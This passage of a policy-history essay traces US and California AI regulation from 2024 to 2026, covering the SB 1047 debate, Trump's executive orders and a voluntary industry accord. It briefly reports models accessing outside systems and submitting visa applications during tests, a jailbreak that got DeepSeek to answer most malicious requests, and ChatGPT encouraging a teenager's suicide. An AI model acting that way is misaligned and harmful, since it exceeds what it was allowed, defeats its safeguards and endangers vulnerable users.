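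Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, first objected to regulation itself. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in March 2024, he and the former senator Phil Gramm contrasted Biden's approach with President Clinton's light regulation of the early internet, which they credited with the boom that followed. Their argument concerns economic cost and would apply equally to an order that never mentioned equity. Its weakness is that the comparison leaves out the danger that the reporting duty addressed, since the early internet could not help anyone design a pathogen.

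Cruz also attacked the equity provisions directly in July 2024, when his committee considered a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. He won an amendment to bar federal policies that would require AI systems to be designed equitably so as to prevent unequal effects on protected groups. The bill never became law, but the amendment shows that Cruz, a leading Republican, tried to strip equity out of federal AI policy in a bill that would have kept the institute. That November he asked the Attorney General to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, had broken the law on foreign agents by trying to influence American policy. Whether the group should have registered is a legal question, and a finding that it should have would not show that its advice was wrong.

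The Republican platform of July 2024 combined the objections. It promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it said hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The charge about left-wing ideas has some basis in the order's civil rights section and NIST's framework, but it describes the rules for developers poorly, since a duty to report tests for biological weapons is not a left-wing idea. The claim about innovation was debatable. Few if any models had reached the reporting threshold by then, so the immediate burden was small, but critics could reasonably worry about a president using emergency industrial powers to collect information about software.

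Some Republicans expected these priorities to shape the new administration. In December 2024, Lee interviewed Jon Askonas, a politics professor with close ties to Republican policymakers (*Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*). Askonas predicted that incoming vice president JD Vance would rank China as the greatest AI threat, censorship second and economic effects third. He said existential risk was "not very compelling" in Washington as a reason to act. His interviewers pointed out that the party was divided, since Elon Musk had supported California's safety bill and Josh Hawley wanted strict federal rules.

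Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. He told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. The new order did not define ideological bias or give an example of it. Trump came closer to defining it in July, in his order on "woke" AI in federal purchasing.

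Vance made the fullest public case at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He mocked an image generator that had depicted George Washington as Black, and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and would never become a tool of censorship. He also raised regulatory capture, saying that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

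That question is worth asking of any proposal, and one can answer it by looking at who would bear the costs. The image generator was Google's Gemini, and its errors have little bearing on whether a government should test models for their ability to hack into power stations. Vance conceded that not all concerns about safety should "go out the window", but his harsher lines overshadowed this.

### New instructions and new names

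In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent a revised agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium, the outside companies, universities and non-profits that worked with the institute. The earlier version had encouraged members to help find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models, for instance by race, gender or age. NIST removed that passage, cut "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, and dropped work on labelling synthetic content. It asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and one group was to develop testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

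That June, the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against foreign regulation of American technology. In July, Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a larger role in evaluating the national security risks of advanced models and instructed NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Ball had recommended a similar compromise eight months earlier.

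Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle belonged to a Labour government, and no British party had campaigned against the institute as "woke". A wish to stay close to Washington may have influenced the timing, though Kyle presented the change as a matter of national security.

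In both countries, the names changed more than the tests did. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards, but not for racial or political bias. Removing bias from the American agreement ended its encouragement of outside research on the subject but did not reduce this kind of testing. The British institute continued to study loss of control after it was renamed a "security" institute, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

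CAISI also kept testing models. Under voluntary agreements with major developers, it evaluates models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In a September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The evaluation also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. A government can have good reasons to care about foreign propaganda, but CAISI was now checking what models said about politics, the kind of work its critics had accused it of doing before.

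The larger loss was developers' federal duty to report dangerous capabilities, which ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. After that, the government learned only what companies agreed to share.

### Early access to models

Trump returned to AI policy on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. According to Newsday (2026), he had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the period for government review had shrunk from 90 days to 30 by the time he signed, a concession to companies.

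The order works in two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). First, the National Security Agency and other bodies develop classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days to examine such a model before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. The order also created a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities. None of the tasks the Service lists concerns civil rights or bias.

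Participation is voluntary, and a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), stresses that the order authorizes no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump revoked. It also warned that developers could decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

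The Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack, but the two overlap. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security directing agencies to make sure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". AI control researchers also study how to make systems steerable and controllable.

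Outsiders cannot easily judge how the new arrangement works. The administration finalized its testing framework in August but still had not released it the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

That summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), and the accord covers existing models as well as future ones.

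*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor assesses them, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but told reporters that companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

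Even people who welcomed the accord reacted to it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment, saying that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord differs from the two executive orders mainly in who does the checking:

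| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Mandatory reporting | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who examines the model | The company, which reports its results | The government, for up to 30 days | The company and an auditor it hires |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, unintended access to systems |

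In October, a government task force told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the directive to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model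 safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

The government's AI testers lost some of their independence. The former AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) said the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

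### Separation from equity or a response to danger

One explanation for these events is that Republicans could accept the testing of powerful models once officials had separated it from equity. Ball had described this as an opportunity but did not predict it. Cruz's amendment and the timing in 2025 both fit this explanation. The administration kept the institute that some Republicans had wanted to abolish, and gave it more to do in the same plan that removed diversity from NIST's framework. It did this a year before models began breaking into other organisations' systems.

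However, equity cannot have been the only obstacle. Trump could have repealed the civil rights section of Biden's order and kept the reporting duty for developers, the part most concerned with weapons and loss of control, but he revoked both. Cruz and Gramm's objection to regulation explains that choice better than dislike of diversity policy does, and it also explains why every agreement Trump has since signed with the companies is voluntary.

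Another explanation, that dangerous incidents changed officials' minds, fits the events of autumn 2026 well. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, the accord's text specifically addresses models that gain unintended access to systems, and the October directive followed a particular incident. But the June order came before the summer's disclosures, so they cannot have caused it. Its benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, which suggests that officials were reacting to what models could now do to computer networks.

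Separating AI testing from equity probably helped the testing office survive 2025, when few officials felt much urgency about AI risk. It does little to explain why Trump went further in 2026, because he hadn't asked for early access to models in the time since the separation was completed. Growing AI capabilities, followed by actual incidents, are the more likely reason. Their effect was limited, since he still cut the review period to suit the industry and let companies choose their own auditors.

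## California's SB 1047 and the open-source developers

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature in February 2024. The bill addressed catastrophic risks from AI, while officials in Washington were arguing over equity and censorship. Some of the state's most prominent Democrats opposed it, Elon Musk endorsed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it that September. Much of the dispute was over whether the bill would end powerful open-weight models.

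### What the final text required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. The bill contained no rules on biased or offensive output. It was aimed at "critical harm", which meant:

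- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime for a person
- other harms of comparable gravity

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, a version of the marginal-risk test that defenders of open models favour.

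The bill required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with a testing procedure. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required a yearly outside audit, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for employees who raised concerns. Fines for safety violations could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

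The shutdown rule applied only to models a developer controlled, so the developer did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies once it had released the weights. Before release, however, its tests had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The ban on unreasonable risk also extended to "derivatives", such as copies combined with other software. Anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning to cross the threshold became the developer of a new covered model. For smaller changes, the original developer could remain responsible, though awkward drafting made the reach of the clause on cheap fine-tuning uncertain. The developer could not use a licence to shift its liability to users.

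Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a developer who published a dangerous model's weights had not taken reasonable care. The bill did not ban open models, but it could have stopped a company from releasing one that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

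### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU endorsed the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, though its letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favoured the bill.

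KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024) quotes a post in which Musk called his endorsement "a tough call." Wiener responded that he and Musk were not fans of each other but had common ground on this subject. Musk was supporting rules that could apply to his own company, which was building large models.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who called it well-intentioned but "ill-informed", and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener's. Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it. The others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in Congress, also opposed the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom*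 (2024) came from eight organisations that described themselves as "from across the ideological spectrum", including the R Street Institute, TechFreedom and local business associations.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it declined to support the bill and asked for changes. After winning several of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". At Anthropic's request, legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before harm had occurred or was imminent. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who run a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought amendments like this one had severely weakened the bill.

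An early version of the bill had passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a wiki entry on the bill, gives the final votes in late August as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. At least two Republicans voted for it in the Assembly. Democrats controlled both chambers, so these totals are weak evidence of bipartisanship. The split among Democrats is better evidence that party did not determine people's positions.

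In a 19 August letter from House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that recent amendments had improved the bill but argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support it. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed for weapons, and wanted legislators to address existing misuse, such as scams and non-consensual pornography. Eshoo had complained about such pornography in her 2022 letter on Stable Diffusion, so her opposition to the bill was partly consistent with her earlier position.

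### The warnings to open-source developers

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and some warnings that were wrong about the final text had been partly right about an earlier version. The table compares four of these warnings with the bill's text.

| Warning | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | Safety statements under penalty of perjury | Civil liability for false statements |
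| Developers must guarantee that a model is safe | "Reasonable assurance", short of full or practical certainty | Reasonable care |
| The "kill switch" would end open models | From June, limited to copies the developer controlled, but with no such limit for "a covered model" | Limited to models and copies the developer controls |
| Developers would be liable for other people's changes | In May, liability stayed with the original developer however much others altered the model | Large-scale fine-tuning makes someone else the developer |

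The prison warning was the least accurate. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the investment firm that led the campaign against the bill, largely accepted this a month later, but objected that executives would have to swear to judgements about future risks and might face prosecution for leaving one out. Chris Lengerich, who organised start-ups against the bill, drew a similar distinction in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, saying that perjury makes sense for statements about the past. This objection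 was reasonable, though much narrower than the letter's claim, and legislators removed the perjury clause.

Opponents had a stronger case against the shutdown rule. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, argued that it would destroy open-source AI because nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. Wiener replied to such claims that he had never intended to require this and that a June amendment had made the point "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz then showed that the point was still unclear, because the amendment limited the rule for derivatives but not for covered models themselves. Brookings agrees that the wording was ambiguous. The objection no longer applied after legislators added the missing words in August.

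Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, since most of the duties fell on "developers", whom the bill defined by the computing thresholds. It had a better argument about growth, pointing out that at least three models had already passed the computing threshold for fine-tuning, when none had 16 months earlier. But the bill also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune, and a state agency that could change the computing thresholds from 2027 could not change those amounts.

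### The developers' own case

The warnings came mainly from investors. Mozilla (2024) made the developers' case more calmly in a letter of 8 August, written with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. The three groups supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, but argued that responsibility should depend on what each party can control. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also thought the bill's definition of open source left out many models that developers release with some restrictions.

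The comparison with a word processor is imperfect. A criminal can write a ransom note just as well by hand, whereas the bill dealt with models that would materially help someone cause a disaster. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, put the complaint better in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). He feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable after someone else modified it. He compared this to telling people never to make raw materials that might end up in something dangerous. Under the final text, a developer who had taken reasonable care would have complied. But a court would decide what was reasonable, perhaps years later, and a company that had published its weights could not correct a mistake in the meantime. The standard was therefore riskier for open developers than for closed ones.

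This also explains why the $100 million threshold did not reassure people with far smaller budgets. In a comment on *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter with 228 signatories, an Nvidia scientist wrote that the open-source community was "reliant on" models from big organisations. If the bill led Meta to stop releasing its largest models, start-ups and academics who built on them would lose out even though the law did not apply to them. Nobody could say how likely that was. Supporters explained who had to comply, but these developers were also concerned about losing the models they built on.

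After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but still asked Newsom to consider the harm to open source. It criticised only one provision in detail, which gave the new Board of Frontier Models power over the computing thresholds but, Mozilla said, no duty to update them as AI proved safe. The final text did require yearly updates to keep the definition focused on models that posed a significant risk, and it reserved one of the board's nine seats for the open-source community, but Mozilla could still doubt that officials would ever relax the rules.

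### Effective altruists and investors

Some opponents presented the bill as the work of effective altruists. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted it "in all but name" and had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had also paid for the AI fellows in Congress. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold services to companies complying with the law. After the press reported his stake, he announced that he would give it up. Astral Codex Ten also credits the bill's sponsors with much of the bill's detail.

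Ball connected the label to a policy argument. He wrote that the center had earlier proposed strict rules for models above 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold. If the bill's sponsors wanted a much lower limit, open-source developers had reason to fear that SB 1047 was a first step. Ball's explanation of Wiener's motives is weaker. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to a housing group that sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. This shows a connection, but not that the money changed Wiener's views on AI.

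Other writers mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who by then was in prison for fraud. From the New World, a newsletter by the head of a group that opposed the bill, listed him first among donors linked to the Center for AI Safety. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* named him among the billionaires behind the AI safety movement. He had been a large donor to effective altruism, but FTX collapsed fifteen months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and neither the fraud nor the donations had any bearing on what the bill required. Critics on the left had already used the same donors' wealth to discredit AI safety.

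Supporters described the critics as investors protecting their profits. In The American Prospect, the journalist Garrison Lovely calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose industry groups opposed the bill. He added that Pelosi's household owned at least $16 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock and options, and that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to speak for "little tech" while holding stakes in OpenAI. Li's article against the bill did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had backed a start-up she founded.

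Readers deserved to know about these interests, but the interests explain only some of the opposition. The three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many constituents worked for such companies, and Lovely's total includes employees' donations. Mozilla is a non-profit that has competed for decades with the firms it was said to be helping. Anyone could also check Li's claim about the shutdown rule against the bill's text.

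Each side accused the other of serving big companies. Several people who signed the open letter called the bill regulatory capture, although three of the largest AI developers were lobbying against it. Lofgren and Eshoo made the argument more carefully, saying that if only a few firms had to comply, they could gain influence over their regulator. That could happen even if the firms had opposed the law at first.

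None of the amendments can be traced to the labels. Legislators changed the rules on perjury, assurance, shutdown and enforcement in response to objections, some of them mistaken, about particular clauses. The labels may have affected how people lobbied or whom they trusted, but no one measured this.

### Polls with different wording

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, polled Californians on the bill several times. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll in August and got very different results.

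| Poll, 2024 | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Republicans in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% | 71% | 44% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% | 72% | 57% |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | 28% | 46% | not reported | not reported |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 62% | 25% | 68% | 53% |

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the Chamber's question in full. In it, the Chamber told people that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive jobs out of California. The question included no argument for the bill and did not mention catastrophic harm or the $100 million threshold. Wiener called it a question about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber defended the wording as taken from the bill's penalties.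 Fines could have reached $30 million for a repeat violation involving a $100 million model, but a company that trains such a model is unlikely to be a small start-up.

The July question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included the opponents' worry about small and open-source developers. Critics still objected to AIPI's polling, so AIPI wrote the September questions with Ball, who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reproduces the wording, which includes the opponents' argument that harming open-source AI would concentrate power and hinder safety research. Support was only three points lower than in early August. The Chamber's result therefore reflects its description of the bill more than public opinion.

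Another question in the September poll presented each side's arguments and named people and groups on each side, including Musk, Hinton and SEIU in favour and Pelosi and Breed against. The supporters' lead narrowed to 15 points, 48 percent to 33. The gap between the parties also shrank, with 50 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans agreeing with the supporters. Naming a Democratic leader against the bill and Musk for it may have made the usual party cues less clear. But all respondents saw the names and arguments together, so the poll cannot separate their effects.

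### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to regulate alone. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He did not mention effective altruism or open-source developers.

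The point about size has some merit, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But most opponents had complained that the bill might cover too many models, and Newsom offered no plan to regulate the small ones. Astral Codex Ten suspected that he was repaying wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall campaign and apparently lobbied against the bill. It relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters and had no direct evidence of a favour. Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

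After the veto, some supporters talked about joining unions and AI ethics campaigners to support a much broader bill. Ball, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He proposed splitting SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and seeking agreement on each.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was close to that proposal, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener left out SB 1047's shutdown rule, yearly audit and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A company that publishes its weights has to explain how it manages the risks, but SB 53 does not make it liable for what others do with the model.

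SB 53 probably met less opposition mainly because it was narrower. In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo had said they would support whistleblower protections and CalCompute, which SB 53 revived, and had welcomed public reporting. Large developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily by then, so compliance would be a small burden. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and the group recommended greater transparency in its report. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Some companies still objected to separate state rules, but by 2025 the industry had shifted much of its effort to persuading Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

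## The fight over state AI laws and the 2026 election campaigns

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Much of the AI industry wanted such a ban, but the proposal split Republicans and never became law. The dispute then moved into the 2026 elections. Two political donor networks, both with money from people who run AI companies, spent tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides.

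### The ten-year ban

Under the House text, no state could for a decade "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems (reproduced in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*). Congress had not passed a general AI law to replace the state ones.

The supporters' main argument was about cost. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects endorsements, including a warning from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups". Fifty sets of rules are harder for a small company to follow than one. Other supporters made a cultural argument. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted one who said that China was not worrying about whether its AI "uses the right pronouns like the state of California is".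 The same supporter said that states could still apply their general laws on privacy and child safety to AI. Tennessee's attorney general, a Republican, disputed this because the ban defined its terms so broadly.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the bill, which passed the House by one vote. In June she admitted that she had not known about the ban, which was on pages 278 and 279, according to PYMNTS. She called it a violation of states' rights and wrote that she would have voted no. By then 40 attorneys general from both parties had objected, as had 260 state legislators (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent). Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" but not the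 loss of their power to protect their citizens. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes how this opposition grew only after the House vote and put many of Trump's usual supporters at odds with his administration.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, so a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. The Daily Signal noted that California would probably do so, since it stood to lose about $1.9 billion and had a budget of about $327 billion. The penalty would have weighed more on poorer states than on California, whose laws the ban's supporters complained about most.

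The Texas Tribune (2025) counted Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among the ban's fiercest Republican opponents in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president could break a tie, so four defections were enough to defeat the ban if every Democrat opposed it. Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and others complained to her office. Blackburn then said in a statement to MeriTalk that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

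On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, on an amendment that Blackburn sponsored with the Democrat Maria Cantwell. A few Republican senators had decided the outcome before the vote, so the total exaggerates how far senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had championed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Mark Beall, who lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there", after which the ban's supporters had nothing to gain by holding out.

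### The conservative case for regulation

These Republicans opposed the ban for several reasons, not all of which were reasons to regulate AI. Greene and the governors appealed to states' rights, an argument about who should make the rules that even a state with no AI laws could accept. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis objected on the same ground and because the ban was unpopular, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

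Children were the most common subject. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years, told Woolf that the ban would undo protections her legislature had just passed, and that it would not meet again for two years. She wanted Texas to regulate lightly, but said "we don't beta-test on our kids". In September 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, told a Senate hearing that ChatGPT had encouraged him and offered to write his suicide note. They were suing OpenAI. Rules to prevent such conversations limit what a chatbot may say, and other conservatives had been calling limits of that kind censorship.

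Angela Paxton's husband, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, also attacked technology companies in the name of children. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that he sued Netflix, WhatsApp and Discord in the last days of his successful primary campaign against Senator John Cornyn. But his position on federal preemption was less clear than his wife's. He did not sign a November 2025 letter to Congress from 36 attorneys general opposing a second attempt to ban state AI laws, according to FOX 4's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws*.

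Fear of job losses put Bannon and Greene on the same side as union leaders and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, with whom they agree on little else. Hawley later introduced a bill with Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would require companies to report how many workers they lay off because of AI.

Some of the objections were religious. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution, traced them to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede humans. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Allen has also written a book against transhumanism, with a foreword by Bannon, so the movement that Gebru and Torres criticize from the left also has opponents on the populist right.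 But a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to go faster, provided that it did so "responsibly".

Most of these arguments reflected distrust of technology companies. Blackburn's list of victims included conservatives because many Republicans believe that the companies suppressed their posts on social media. Marc Andreessen had used the same grievance in 2023 to argue that governments should leave AI alone, while Blackburn saw it as a reason to supervise the companies. The grievance can support either policy, depending on whether a person fears censorship more from companies or from the government.

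Extinction risk was a smaller part of the case. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta together about LLaMA, proposed a federal programme to test the most advanced models for dangers including loss of control.

Because its members have so many different motives, the coalition is better at stopping a law than at writing one. To defeat the ban, they only had to agree that it was bad. A rule on chatbots for minors would satisfy Angela Paxton but do nothing about biological weapons, and a testing programme for dangerous models would not protect jobs.

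### The claim that state laws impose ideology

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn. The National Association of Attorneys General announced the letter that Ken Paxton did not sign in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). In December, negotiators dropped the preemption language from the annual defence bill.

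Days later, on 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order gives three objections to state AI laws: fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups; some states regulate business beyond their borders; and state laws are "increasingly responsible for requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models".

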